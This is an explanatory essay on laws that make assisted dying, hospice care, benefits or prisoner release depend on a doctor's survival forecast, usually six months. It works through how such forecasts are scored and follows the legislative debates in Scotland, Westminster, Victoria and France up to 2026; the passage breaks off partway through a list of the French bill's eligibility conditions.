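# Survival Forecasts as Legal Eligibility Limits: What Happens When the Law Sets Its Line Where Prediction Is Weakest

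## Laws that depend on a forecast of death, and how such forecasts are judged

A prognosis limit is a legal rule that gives a right or benefit only to people whom a clinician expects to die within a stated time, most often six months. In some US states, New Zealand and most of Australia, these limits determine who may have assisted dying, in which a doctor lawfully supplies or gives a lethal drug at a patient's request. Other prognosis limits determine who gets publicly funded hospice care, who can claim certain welfare benefits quickly, and which dying prisoners may go home. Clinicians predict death fairly well when it is days away or more than a year off, but much less well in the months between, where most of these limits fall.

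Suppose a man in Oregon with advanced heart failure asks his doctor for a drug to end his life. Under the state's statute, as set out in the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon's Death with Dignity Act*, he must be a capable adult with a "terminal disease", defined as an incurable and irreversible disease that will, "within reasonable medical judgment, produce death within six months". His attending physician decides whether he meets this definition, which depends on a forecast, and a consulting physician must then examine him, read his records and confirm the finding in writing. He must ask twice aloud, at least 15 days apart, and once in writing, and he can withdraw at any point.

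The same statute lets the man skip the 15-day wait if his attending physician confirms that he will probably die before it ends. Oregon's doctors may therefore have to forecast survival over two periods, six months to decide whether a patient is eligible and about two weeks to decide whether he can skip the wait.

Both doctors must answer yes or no, and the statute gives no percentage that would separate the two answers, which is normal for such laws. The French government asked the national health authority, HAS, how doctors might judge a "medium-term" prognosis. HAS (2025) looked at the assisted dying laws of the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Austria. All of them had a time limit, but HAS noted that they do not specify how a doctor is to assess the prognosis.

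### The limits and their wording

New Zealand's *End of Life Choice Act* (2019) also requires two doctors to find that the person is likely to die within six months. The person must also be in an advanced state of irreversible decline and suffering unbearably. The doctor has to tell the person the prognosis and explain that assisted dying is irreversible. Once found eligible, the person picks a date and may postpone it by up to six months, which is as long as the prognosis limit.

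Australia's time limits for voluntary assisted dying vary by state and territory. *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025*, a briefing for the Victorian parliament (Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues, 2025), lists the limits. In Victoria, New South Wales, South Australia, Tasmania and Western Australia, a person must be expected to die within six months, or within 12 months for neurodegenerative conditions such as motor neurone disease. Tasmania also allows exemptions from its six-month limit. Queensland uses 12 months for everyone. The Australian Capital Territory has no fixed limit and instead requires that the person be "approaching the end of their life". The Victorian limit is the one in force in October 2025, when the state government introduced a bill to replace it with 12 months for all conditions.

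The other laws grant care, money or liberty, and their makers have left more room for forecasts to be wrong. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people, pays for hospice care for patients with a prognosis of six months or less. eCFR's *Certification of terminal illness*, part of the online federal code, requires both the hospice's doctor and the patient's own attending physician, if there is one, to certify the prognosis at the start. After that, the hospice's doctor can certify it alone. According to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the first two periods of care last 90 days each, followed by an unlimited number of 60-day periods. From the third period on, someone from the hospice must first see the patient face to face. Because the doctor makes a new six-month forecast for each period, a patient can stay for years if each forecast is reasonable. A patient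 who improves can leave, and under eCFR's *Discharge from hospice care*, ordinary Medicare cover then resumes and the patient may return if they become eligible again.

In Britain, people near the end of life can claim some benefits faster, usually at a higher rate and without a medical assessment. The UK Parliament's *Social Security (Special Rules for End of Life) Act 2022* (2022) raised the life-expectancy limit for these claims from six months to 12. The government's *Promotional material* for the scheme dates the change to April 2022 for Universal Credit and Employment and Support Allowance and to 3 April 2023 for the disability benefits. Ministers' reasons, as the House of Lords Library (2022) summarised them, included the trouble the old rule caused people whose prognosis was uncertain.

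The statutory test and the form that clinicians fill in do not match. The statute requires that death "can reasonably be expected", while the form, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Send an SR1 medical evidence form*, is for patients whose death within 12 months would not surprise the clinician. The form's test is a version of the surprise question ("Would you be surprised if this person died within the next ..."), which palliative care teams use to identify people near the end of life. The two tests can give different results because a doctor can be unsurprised by a death she does not expect. Scotland has gone further for the disability benefits it now runs itself. A doctor or nurse confirms a terminal illness however long the person may live, according to Social Security Scotland's *When to complete a BASRiS, SR1 or a DS1500 form*.

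The Dutch limit is shorter, at three months, and its current status is unclear. Jansen, Lerou and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care*, studied the publicly funded package of terminal care that ran until the end of 2014 and report that the health ministry has since dropped the three-month criterion. But Palliaweb's *Handreiking financiering palliatieve zorg 2026* (2025), a guide to paying for palliative care, still quotes a three-month definition from the decree on long-term care. Palliaweb's *Afschaffing terminaliteitsverklaring* (2021) reports that doctors no longer need to sign a separate certificate of terminal illness, except for patients who buy their care with a personal budget.

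The rule for prisoners in England and Wales is the least clear. The Justice Secretary can free a dying prisoner early if, among other conditions, death is likely "very soon". The prison service took this to mean within three months, according to The BMJ's *It appears that current legislation risks inadvertently favouring those with cancer*. In March 2026 the Bishop of Gloucester asked the government whether a three-month prognosis is required. The minister, Lord Timpson, replied that the power is for exceptional circumstances and pointed to the policy framework, as reported in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Gloucester asks about compassionate release of prisoners* (2026).

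| Law | Horizon | Wording | Who certifies | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying, Oregon | 6 months | "will, within reasonable medical judgment, produce death within six months" | Attending and consulting physicians | The patient can withdraw until taking the drug; after that, no |
| Assisted dying, New Zealand | 6 months | "likely to end the person's life within 6 months" | Attending doctor and an independent doctor | As in Oregon; the patient can also postpone |
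| Assisted dying, Australian states | 6 months, or 12 for neurodegenerative conditions; 12 for all in Queensland | Victoria: "expected to cause death within six months" | Victoria: two doctors, and in October 2025 a third for neurodegenerative conditions | After the patient takes or receives the drug, no |
| Medicare hospice care, US | 6 months, renewable | Expected to live six months at most "if the terminal illness runs its normal course" | Hospice doctor, plus the attending physician at the start | Yes: discharge, return to ordinary cover, later re-entry |
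| Fast-track benefits, UK | 12 months (6 until 2022–23) | Statute: death "can reasonably be expected"; form: "you would not be surprised" | GP, consultant, hospice doctor, specialty doctor or senior specialist nurse | It is a payment; living longer brings no penalty for patient or clinician |
| Terminal care, Netherlands | 3 months | Life expectancy "shorter than three months" in the treating doctor's judgment (translated) | Treating doctor | Care can stop, though under the old package eligibility lasted until death |
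| Early release of prisoners, England and Wales | 3 months, on the prison service's reading | Death expected "very soon" | The Justice Secretary decides | Yes: the policy framework covers recall to prison |

Only the top three rows involve an irreversible decision, and their forecasts are also harder to check. If a hospice patient lives for two years, we know the certificate was wrong. But if a patient takes a lethal drug in the second month, there is no evidence of whether the forecast was right, so researchers have to judge such forecasts mostly on other patients.

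### Scoring a forecast

HAS defines a prognosis as the probability that a patient will develop a particular outcome over a particular period. Clinicians express it as a length of time ("about four months"), a category ("less than six months") or a percentage. The laws in the table use the crudest form, a yes-or-no category. Yes-or-no forecasts need different scores from percentages, and much confusion in this field comes from using one kind of score to answer a question that requires the other.

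In a hypothetical example, doctors assess 1,000 seriously ill people on the same day and predict whether each will die within six months. They predict that 350 will. Six months later, 400 of the 1,000 have died.

| | Died within six months | Alive at six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors said yes | 245 | 105 (wrongly admitted) | 350 |
| Doctors said no | 155 (wrongly excluded) | 495 | 650 |
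| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of people forecast to die within the horizon who do so, here 245 out of 350, or 70%. Sensitivity is the share of deaths within the horizon that doctors forecast, here 245 out of 400, or 61%. The first measure is more relevant to the fear that the law will let in people with years to live, and the second to the fear that it will shut out the dying. Overall accuracy, 740 correct forecasts in 1,000, is less useful than it looks, because a doctor who forecast that everyone would survive the horizon would be right 600 times.

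"Wrongly" refers only to the outcome. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 70% chance of dying within the legal time limit, and says the patient qualifies, may have judged well even if the patient is alive a year later.

If doctors raise one score without getting better at forecasting, the other tends to fall. Suppose they become more cautious and say yes only for the 150 patients they feel surest about, and perhaps 135 of those die within the time limit. Positive predictive value rises to 90%, and the number of patients wrongly admitted falls from 105 to 15. But sensitivity drops to 34%, and the number wrongly excluded rises from 155 to 265.

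Jansen and colleagues followed 40,659 people who received the Dutch care package in nursing homes and homes for the elderly between 2009 and 2014. Of these, 87.6% died within 90 days of becoming eligible, which is a high positive predictive value at three months. But half died within 15 days, which suggests that many people qualified only when death was already close. The records cannot be used to calculate sensitivity because they leave out people who died within three months without ever qualifying.

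Positive predictive value also depends on the share of patients who will die within the forecast period. The same doctors correctly predict death for 61% of the patients who will die within six months and wrongly predict it for 17.5% of those who will live (105 of 600). If they assessed 1,000 healthier patients, of whom only 100 would die within six months, they would correctly predict about 61 of those deaths and wrongly predict death for about 158 of the other 900 patients. Their positive predictive value would fall from 70% to 28%, although their skill would be the same. A figure from a hospice ward therefore transfers badly to a general clinic.

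Two other scores suit forecasts given as a percentage or a ranking. One is discrimination, which is how well forecasts rank people who die sooner above those who die later. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms. For a fixed horizon, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who died within it was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the example there are 400 × 600, or 240,000, such pairs. The doctors rank 121,275 of them correctly (245 × 495) and 16,275 the wrong way round (155 × 105). The remaining 102,450 are ties, because the doctors gave both people the same answer. With half the ties counted, the AUROC is (121,275 + 51,225) ÷ 240,000, or about 0.72.

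A forecast is well calibrated if its percentages match what happens across groups. Among people given a 60% chance of dying within six months, for example, about 60% should die within six months. Calibration is desirable in any forecast, but it is a weak test on its own, because forecasts with very different AUROCs can all be perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who knows only that 400 of these 1,000 people will die within six months could give each of them a 40% chance and be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.5. Converting the doctors' answers into percentages, 70% for everyone in the yes group and 24% for everyone in the no group, also gives perfect calibration, but with an AUROC of 0.72. An oracle who gave 100% to the 400 who will die and 0% to the rest would be just as well calibrated, with an AUROC of 1.

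Good calibration alone therefore cannot show whether a forecast distinguishes one patient from another. Even though the doctors' forecast is better than nothing, the man in Oregon who lands in the yes group learns only that he is among 350 people, of whom 245 will die within six months. The statute requires a judgment about him individually, but neither he nor his doctors can tell whether he will be one of the 245.

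People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what the law should do. Some would keep a fixed six-month limit despite its errors. Others would change the limit or remove it, as Queensland, Scotland and the Australian Capital Territory have done in different ways. Some object to using a forecast over any period to allow an irreversible decision.

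## The case for keeping a fixed six-month limit

People who want to keep the six-month limit argue that a law on assisted dying needs a boundary, that six months roughly marks the difference between being ill and dying, and that the other safeguards make its errors tolerable. They rarely claim that doctors can tell who will die within six months. Their model is Oregon, whose law has kept the same definition of terminal disease since it took effect in 1997. In Britain, the campaign group Dignity in Dying has long asked for a law like Oregon's, as have the sponsors of the last two Westminster bills, the Labour MPs Kim Leadbeater and Lauren Edwards.

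Sam Ahmedzai, a retired consultant in palliative medicine, makes the most direct medical argument for the limit. In *Experts are divided over six-month safeguard for assisted dying* (Sleeman and Ahmedzai, 2025), Katherine Sleeman, a professor of palliative care at King's College London, thinks the limit makes the law more palatable without making it safer. Ahmedzai replies that dying patients want a guide and do not expect precision.

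### Where the six months came from

The six-month limit began as a rule about public money when Congress created the Medicare hospice benefit in 1982. Patients who chose the benefit gave up Medicare payment for treatment aimed at a cure. Voters in Washington state in 1991 and California in 1992 rejected assisted dying proposals that used the same limit. When Oregon's voters approved one in 1994, doctors there had been certifying hospice patients under the six-month limit for about a decade. Neither the Medicare statute nor Oregon's gives a reason for the number. Oregon most likely used it because six months had by then become the usual American meaning of "terminal".

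Nobody seems to have chosen the six-month limit because doctors forecast well at that distance. Sleeman calls it arbitrary and says it could as easily be four months or eight. Ahmedzai offers a reasonable defence after the fact. He argues that shorter forecasts are more reliable, which favours a short limit, but that a limit much below six months might leave a patient too little time to organise a peaceful death. On that reasoning, six months is a compromise between reliability and time, and five or eight months would do about as well.

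The Westminster bill required that death "can reasonably be expected within six months", according to Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026), which reproduces the official record. British doctors would have recognised this wording because it is close to Britain's old six-month test for fast-track benefits. But Parliament had already lengthened the benefits limit to 12 months by then.

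### What the line is for

Kit Malthouse, a Conservative who backed Leadbeater's bill, told the Commons in June 2025 that MPs had a responsibility "to draw lines where there are none", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate. Supporters like him see assisted dying as help with a death that is already approaching. The broadcaster Esther Rantzen, who is terminally ill, speaks of people "shortening their own deaths".

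Without a time limit, "terminally ill" can cover many people. The Scottish bill at first applied to anyone with an advanced, progressive condition from which they could not recover and which would probably cause their premature death. Pam Duncan-Glancy, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, told the committee examining the bill that she would qualify. She was 44 and had lived with juvenile arthritis since she was a baby, according to *McArthur Bill Committee refuses to limit eligibility to those close to death*, by Care Not Killing, a campaign group that opposes assisted dying.

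A six-month limit excludes someone with decades of stable arthritis however badly doctors forecast, because no careful doctor would certify that she is about to die. The forecasting errors arise among people who are already gravely ill. Daniel Johnson, the Labour MSP who proposed a limit for Scotland, wanted assisted dying for those "whose life is measured in months rather than years". For that purpose, it matters little if a patient lives ten months after a six-month forecast, although positive predictive value counts her as an error just like a patient who lives ten years. So this defence of the limit depends less on how many people doctors wrongly admit than on how long those people would have lived. The limit does roughly what its supporters want if most would have died within a year or so, but not if many would have lived for several years.

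Johnson also thought a stated period would make the law harder to widen later, according to STV News' *MSPs reject bid to limit assisted dying to those with six months*. Sleeman expects the opposite, since she thinks a law that rests on an arbitrary number is more likely to be widened. Oregon has kept its six-month limit for nearly 30 years, but Victoria's government proposed 12 months for everyone only six years after its law took effect. A stated limit makes any change easy to see, but legislators can still change it.

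### Doctors already certify prognosis

Ahmedzai points out that prognosis already determines which drugs some patients can have and when doctors refer them to palliative care. Cancer is the most common illness among people who seek assisted dying, and it also has the most extensive survival data. Thousands of studies have produced tables, scores and algorithms that can indicate whether someone is more or less likely to live three, six or 12 months, though they cannot predict the date of death.

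Doctors' long experience with hospice and benefit forms shows that they will sign such certificates and that a public system can run on them. It is much weaker evidence that the certificates are right. An unsure doctor can reasonably give the patient the benefit of the doubt on a hospice form, because the next form is due within 90 days, and on a benefits form, because nobody will penalise the patient for living longer. The same doctor might be stricter if the patient were asking for a lethal drug, or might be just as generous. We cannot tell which from experience with reversible decisions.

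Ahmedzai would have doctors review the prognosis of assisted dying patients every two to three months, a practice taken from hospice care. A review could identify a patient who is doing better than expected, if the patient has not yet taken the drug.

The supporters' other evidence comes from places that already have such laws. In September 2026, 11 senior Australian palliative care clinicians and assisted dying providers wrote to MPs at Westminster. Healthcare Today's *Assisted dying bill returns to Commons* (2026) reported their main points, which were that more than 80% of Australians who seek assisted dying have also had palliative care and that, in the clinicians' experience, the two go together. As reported, they did not argue for six months in particular. The named signatories include doctors from South Australia and Western Australia, where the limit is six months for most conditions.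 But the Australian record also includes Queensland, where the limit is 12 months for everyone, so it supports having a prognosis limit more than it supports setting that limit at six months.

### Whether a second doctor helps

Most laws with a six-month limit on assisted dying require two doctors to agree, and supporters treat this as protection against a mistaken forecast. Ahmedzai would have the two doctors give their prognoses independently and explain their reasoning. The second doctor adds less protection the more the two tend to make the same mistakes.

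Of the 1,000 hypothetical patients in the previous section, one doctor forecast death within six months for 350, and 245 of them died in that time. Suppose admission also requires a yes from a second doctor of equal skill. If the second always repeats the first's answer, the same 350 patients are admitted. If the two make their errors independently, both say yes to 61.25% × 61.25% of the 400 who will die within six months, which is 150 people, and to 17.5% × 17.5% of the 600 who will not, which is 18. The middle column below shows the results when the second doctor repeats the first's answer half the time and judges independently the other half.

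| | Second doctor always repeats the first | Repeats half the time | Fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted and died within six months | 245 | 198 | 150 |
| Wrongly admitted | 105 | 62 | 18 |
| Wrongly excluded | 155 | 202 | 250 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 76% | 89% |

If the two doctors' judgments were fully independent, far fewer patients would be wrongly admitted, though 250 of the 400 who were in fact dying would be shut out. But their judgments are unlikely to be close to independent, because both doctors read the same scans and notes and may use the same prognostic tools. If a tumour responds to treatment better than anyone could have predicted from the file, both will be wrong. Choosing a second doctor from another hospital does not prevent this, although it may catch a careless or overeager colleague.

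The Scottish Parliament considered several ways to make the second opinion more independent, and *Assisted Dying for Terminally Ill Adults (Scotland) Bill* (Robson, 2026), a briefing by the parliament's research service, lists the outcomes. MSPs rejected an amendment that would have disqualified a second doctor who had discussed the case with the first or seen the first's assessment notes. They also rejected compulsory referral to a specialist in the patient's illness, and kept referral for cases where a doctor had doubts. But they required both doctors to write a report giving their evidence and reasons, which would at least let a reviewer see whether the second had only copied the first.

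Another rejected amendment would have made anyone a doctor found ineligible wait 12 months before seeking a new assessment. Without some such rule, a patient can keep asking until two doctors agree, which weakens the protection shown in the table. But the proposed wait was twice as long as the six-month limit, and a patient refused because she probably had eight months to live would most likely have died before she could ask again.

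The Westminster bill added a panel of a lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker to the two doctors. The panel could look for coercion or doubtful capacity, but its role would not include forecasting survival.

### The request is voluntary

Some supporters think choice matters more than the accuracy of forecasts. Lord Young of Norwood Green, a Labour peer, told the Lords in February 2026 that predicting death is not a precise science, but that the bill was about people's right to choose. Marie Tidball, a disabled Labour MP, also puts choice first in *Why I'm co-sponsoring the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026), where she writes that others too often take control away from disabled people. Ahmedzai adds that nobody will force a patient who outlives the prognosis to take the drug. According to the Australian clinicians, about a third of people approved for the drug never take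 it, and even having the option is a comfort.

A mistaken forecast is less serious when the patient must consent than it would be if doctors decided alone. But consent doesn't correct the forecast, which the patient hears from the doctors whose judgment is in question. A patient who believes she has four months to live may choose differently from one who believes she has two years.

Sleeman asks why, if assisted dying is good for those who choose it, the law should restrict it with an arbitrary period. Supporters of the limit can answer that a patient's request shows only what the patient wants, and that the state uses the limit to decide whom it is willing to help. But deciding whether a patient falls within the limit still requires a forecast, however freely the patient chose.

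### What the public supports

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British medical ethics body, found that support for legalising assisted dying in England rises when people are confident in the safeguards. Sleeman and Ahmedzai report that 70% supported access to assisted dying for people with six months or less to live, and 64% supported it for those with up to 12. Sleeman reads this as a sign that the limit may be more of a campaigning tactic than a safeguard.

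The gap is only six points, and a clear majority supports either limit. Other polls suggest that the limit is not why people support assisted dying. In Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Thirteenth sitting) Debate* (2025), an MP cites a poll in which two thirds of Britons backed access for people with neurodegenerative diseases, who can often expect to live longer than six months when they ask for it. In Scotland, the National Centre for Social Research found 81% in favour of assisted dying for people with a terminal diagnosis. The Scottish Liberal Democrats, the party of the Scottish bill's sponsor, published polling in *No excuses* (2026) that showed majority support in every constituency. It appeared on 9 March 2026, the day before MSPs voted to add a time limit.

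Public unease about assisted dying for people with longer prognoses is a legitimate reason for legislators to prefer a shorter limit, however accurately doctors can predict survival. People who want assisted dying confined to the last six months of life have a view about who should qualify, and they can hold it without believing that doctors can reliably identify those people.

### The limit in two parliaments

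Liam McArthur introduced the Scottish bill in March 2024 without a time limit. MSPs approved it in principle in May 2025. That November Johnson asked the health committee to add a six-month limit, and the committee refused. The Scottish Parliament's list of amendments from that stage also includes one that set the limit at three months and one that required a doctor to establish the six months "with reasonable certainty".

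McArthur had also opposed a limit, telling the BBC that it could be arbitrary, inflexible and sometimes "very difficult to establish with any great degree of certainty". By February 2026 he was ready to accept one, though his opinion of doctors' forecasts had not improved. BBC News' *MSP behind assisted dying bill backs change to eligibility rules* gives his reasons. He hoped a limit would reassure undecided MSPs before a close final vote, and he said the prognosis model "seems to work in a way that doesn't cause undue problems" in parts of Australia and the United States. During the debate in March he added that the change would bring Scotland into line with laws abroad and with the Westminster bill. His party also mentioned Jersey's newly passed law.

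On 10 March MSPs voted for Johnson's amendment by 70 to 47, with six abstentions, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026). Duncan-Glancy, who had objected that the open-ended definition would include her, now objected that a timescale would be meaningless until doctors could forecast more precisely. An opponent of the whole bill can consistently make both objections, but together they left McArthur with no wording that would have satisfied her. The bill fell a week later by 69 votes to 57, with one abstention. LabourList (2026) reported that Johnson voted against it because of concerns about oversight and safety mechanisms.

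Leadbeater's bill at Westminster included the six-month limit from the start. It passed all its Commons stages, though its majority shrank, and then stalled in the House of Lords, where members tabled more than 1,200 amendments. On 24 April 2026 Baroness Hayter, a Labour supporter of the bill, told the Lords that it had run out of time because of the number of amendments and the length of the speeches. A bill must pass both houses within one parliamentary session, so this one lapsed.

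Lauren Edwards MP reintroduced the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill on 17 June. Her version matched the one MPs had passed, except for three minor amendments agreed in the Lords, according to Humanists UK's *Lauren Edwards MP's Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill published* (2026). On 11 September MPs rejected it at second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle, by 286 to 270 (Hits Radio, *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales*).

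| Date | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2024 | Commons, second reading | 330 | 275 |
| 13 May 2025 | Scottish Parliament, approval in principle | 70 | 56 |
| 20 June 2025 | Commons, third reading (final Commons vote) | 314 | 291 |
| 10 March 2026 | Scottish Parliament, adding the six-month limit | 70 | 47 |
| 17 March 2026 | Scottish Parliament, final vote | 57 | 69 |
| 11 September 2026 | Commons, second reading of the reintroduced bill | 270 | 286 |

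Between June 2025 and September 2026, votes for the Westminster bill fell by 44 and votes against it fell by five. Alexandra Mullock, a professor of health law at Manchester, counts 37 Labour MPs who backed the bill at third reading but did not vote for it again (*Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, 2026). Mullock thinks the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wanted to improve palliative and social care first, may have influenced some of them.

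Opponents in both parliaments spoke mostly about coercion and gaps in care, so the votes are a poor test of legislators' views on the six-month limit. But forecasting did come up. ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026) quotes Zubir Ahmed, a Labour MP and surgeon, on being asked whether a patient has six months to live: "I am as often wrong as I am right."

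## The case for a longer limit, a shorter one or none

People who share Zubir Ahmed's doubts about six-month forecasts do not all oppose assisted dying. Some want lawmakers to set the limit where forecasting errors do less harm, and others want no time limit. Victoria has extended its limit to 12 months. A committee of the French Senate tried to set one of a few days. The French National Assembly chose to have none, after the national health authority, HAS, told the government that doctors cannot predict when an individual patient will die.

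### Twelve months

Victoria's parliament passed its change in November 2025. From 19 April 2027, doctors assessing anyone for assisted dying in the state will ask whether they expect the person to die within 12 months, whatever the illness. The Victorian Department of Health's *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying* lists the other changes. The minimum time between a patient's first and final requests will fall from nine days to five. At least one of the two assessing doctors will need one year's experience since qualifying as a specialist or GP, instead of five. Patients with a neurodegenerative condition who are expected to live between six and 12 months will no longer need a third doctor to assess their prognosis.

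The department gives no reason for the longer limit, but these changes all make the process quicker or easier. The longer limit also restores the 12 months that the expert panel that designed Victoria's law recommended in 2017. The government accepted six months for most illnesses to get the bill through the upper house. In 2021 Queensland chose 12 months for all illnesses on the advice of its law reform commission, which preferred a single limit and wanted people to have more time to apply.

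Both of the commission's reasons have some force. Under Victoria's present law, a woman with heart failure faces a stricter rule than a man with motor neurone disease even if each probably has nine months to live, and it is hard to see why she should. Time matters because patients cannot apply until their doctors think they will die within the limit, and doctors tend to overestimate how long dying patients have. A patient certified as having six months may really have three, and must complete two assessments and several requests in that time.

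Neither reason depends on doctors forecasting better at 12 months than at six. HAS concluded that uncertainty grows with the horizon, which suggests that 12-month forecasts are less accurate. A 12-month limit can still produce a higher share of correct certificates, because more people die within 12 months than within six.

In the first section's example, 400 of 1,000 hypothetical patients die within six months. Suppose another 240 die in the next six months, for a total of 640 within the year. Suppose too that the doctors are as skilled at 12 months as at six, correctly forecasting 61% of the deaths and wrongly forecasting death for 17.5% of the survivors. Finally, suppose they find the nearest deaths easiest to spot, and forecast death within the year for 300 of the 400 patients who die within six months.

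| | Six-month limit | 12-month limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die within the limit | 400 | 640 |
| Admitted | 350 | 455 |
| Admitted and died within the limit | 245 | 392 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 86% |
| Wrongly admitted | 105 | 63 |
| Wrongly excluded | 155 | 248 |
| Refused, but died within six months | 155 | 100 |
| Admitted, but lived longer than six months | 105 | 155 |

Positive predictive value rises from 70% to 86% under the 12-month limit, although the doctors are no better at telling patients apart (their AUROC is 0.72 under both limits). It would rise even if they were worse. If they correctly predicted only 55% of the deaths within a year and wrongly predicted death for 25% of the survivors, 352 of the 442 people they admitted, or 80%, would die within the year. A government would be wrong to cite such a figure as proof that 12-month forecasts are more reliable.

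The last two rows show that the longer limit excludes 55 fewer people who are in their last six months and admits 50 more who will live longer than six months. The number of people wrongly excluded rises only because the group now includes 148 who die in the second half of the year, whom a six-month limit would have correctly excluded. This trade-off should appeal to anyone who thinks the law exists to spare dying people a bad end, but not to anyone who wants to keep assisted dying for the last few months of life, and better forecasting would not change either view.

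Victoria's decision to drop the third assessment fits the first attitude. Until now the state has asked for an extra opinion when doctors had to forecast beyond six months. From 2027, two doctors will make that forecast for every applicant.

### Hours to days

France has had a very short prognosis limit since 2016, though for a different purpose. Under the Claeys-Leonetti law, a patient with a serious and incurable illness can ask for deep sedation until death if treatment cannot relieve the suffering and death is expected in the "short term". France's health authority (HAS) and the European Association for Palliative Care take that to mean within hours or days.

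The Senate's social affairs committee rewrote the assisted dying bill around the same limit. Its summary of 7 January, *Droit à l'aide à mourir* (Sénat, 2026), explains why. The committee wanted the law to be for people who are going to die, rather than for people who want to die. It thought the Assembly's version, which had no time limit, gave up on any medically reliable estimate of life expectancy. It added that the limit would have to be fairly short for the estimate to be reliable.

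The committee had a good case on forecasting, since clinicians predict death most accurately when it is hours or days away. But a limit that short helps very few people, and nearly all of them could already have had deep sedation. Palliative care teams use deep sedation in 0.9% of cases in the terminal phase, according to the committee. The Assembly's rapporteurs, the MPs who steered the bill, complained that the committee had removed most of its substance. Vigier, Liso and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires sociales* that the criteria would have stayed the same as in the 2016 law. The French right-to-die association ADMD objected in its statement *Aide à mourir* (2026) that the limit would exclude people with slow-moving illnesses.

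*Aide à mourir* (Walter, 2026) reports one such case, from evidence that France Assos Santé, a federation of patients' groups, gave senators in private. A woman described her husband, who had a neurodegenerative disease and was choking more and more often. He was already receiving palliative care, but doctors refused him deep sedation because they did not think he was close enough to death, and he was told to stop eating. Under the committee's bill, doctors would have had to refuse him a lethal drug on the same ground.

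His doctors may well have been right about how long he had. The usual count of wrongly excluded patients includes only those who die within the time limit, so it leaves out people like him. A very short limit can therefore score very well on every measure of forecasting while excluding most of the people whom supporters of assisted dying want to help.

The committee replied that such cases are exceptional, citing a study at the Jeanne Garnier palliative care centre in which 90% of the requests to die that patients made on admission disappeared during their care. France Assos Santé accepted that the cases are uncommon but considered them no less urgent. Its other two testimonies concerned people who did get deep sedation, one of whom took more than a week to die. So the committee's bill would have offered a few patients a new option, a quicker death than sedation gives.

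Even they might have had trouble using it. Under the Assembly's text, the doctor has up to 15 days to decide, and the patient must then wait at least two more days. A person with days to live could easily die first. Oregon avoids this by letting such patients skip its 15-day wait.

The committee's compromise failed twice on the Senate floor. The second time, on 11 May 2026, senators voted down the article establishing the principle of medical help to die by 151 to 118, with 58 abstentions. In July the committee published another summary under the same title, Sénat's *Droit à l'aide à mourir* (2026), which attributes the failure to a three-way split. Some senators wanted no lethal act of any kind, some wanted the Assembly's version, and too few wanted the compromise.

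### How France dropped the time limit

In 2022 France's national ethics committee suggested that any assisted dying law should cover adults whose illness threatened their lives in the "medium term", by which it meant a few weeks or months. The government used the phrase in its bill of April 2024. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, said it could mean 12 months at most. When HAS searched the medical literature, it found nothing on "medium-term" prognosis.

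The health minister, Catherine Vautrin, had asked HAS on 22 April 2024 to explain how doctors should assess it. MPs changed the wording before HAS answered. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the special committee examining the bill replaced "short or medium term" with a serious and incurable illness "in an advanced or terminal phase", and the government said it wanted the original back. Christine Pires Beaune, a Socialist MP, called the new wording a lesser evil, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of the debate. That June President Macron dissolved the Assembly, and the bill lapsed. In November a new minister, Geneviève Darrieussecq, asked HAS to define "advanced phase" as well and to supply objective criteria.

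HAS brought together health professionals and patients' groups, heard outside experts, and answered on 30 April 2025. It had found no medical consensus on using either term to predict when an individual will die, and no objective criteria that would work for every patient. HAS reasoned that doctors' forecasts for individuals are too uncertain whichever tool they use. The tools describe groups, and HAS called it a mistake to treat a group's median survival as one person's prognosis. It added that patients' and doctors' own feelings enter into their estimates of how much time is left.

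The strongest part of HAS's argument is the one about groups and individuals, which is also the difficulty the man in Oregon faced. But it proves less than HAS claimed. Nearly every medical decision applies knowledge about groups to a single patient, as when a surgeon quotes the risk of an operation. HAS established that doctors cannot show with scientific certainty that a given person will die within a given time, which rules out a law that demands certainty. It does not rule out a law that requires only that death within six months be more likely than not, provided legislators accept that many of the people who qualify would otherwise have lived longer than six months.

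HAS also cited foreign practice in support, writing that no European country had adopted a time criterion. Its own background report, however, lists Austria, where the law defines the "terminal phase" as an illness that doctors expect to cause death within six months. This conflicts with HAS's claim less than it seems to, because Austria also admits people with serious, lasting illnesses who are not dying, and the six-month definition mainly cuts the waiting period for dying patients from 12 weeks to two. Austrian doctors still have to forecast death at six months, but a wrong forecast only makes the patient's wait too long or too short.

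In the same opinion, HAS described an advanced phase without reference to time, as the entry into an irreversible process in which the patient's health worsens and quality of life suffers. HAS did not present this as the objective test the minister had asked for, and said it had found no alternative criterion that would serve better. Its experts advised moving away from prediction altogether, towards long conversations about the end of life between the patient, relatives and carers.

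Olivier Falorni, a centrist MP, had by then reintroduced the assisted dying provisions as his own bill. On 19 May 2025 the Assembly adopted an amendment, and an identical one from the government, that copied the HAS description into Article 4 and made it a test for eligibility. Firmin Le Bodo, Magnier and colleagues (2025) argued in *Amendement n° 2691* that the wording required medical certainty and guaranteed that only patients whose illness was surely leading to death would qualify, although HAS had not promised that it would do either.

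The final text, in Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l'aide à mourir* (2026), has five conditions, and a person must meet all of them:

- be at least 18;
- be French, or live in France on a stable and lawful basis;
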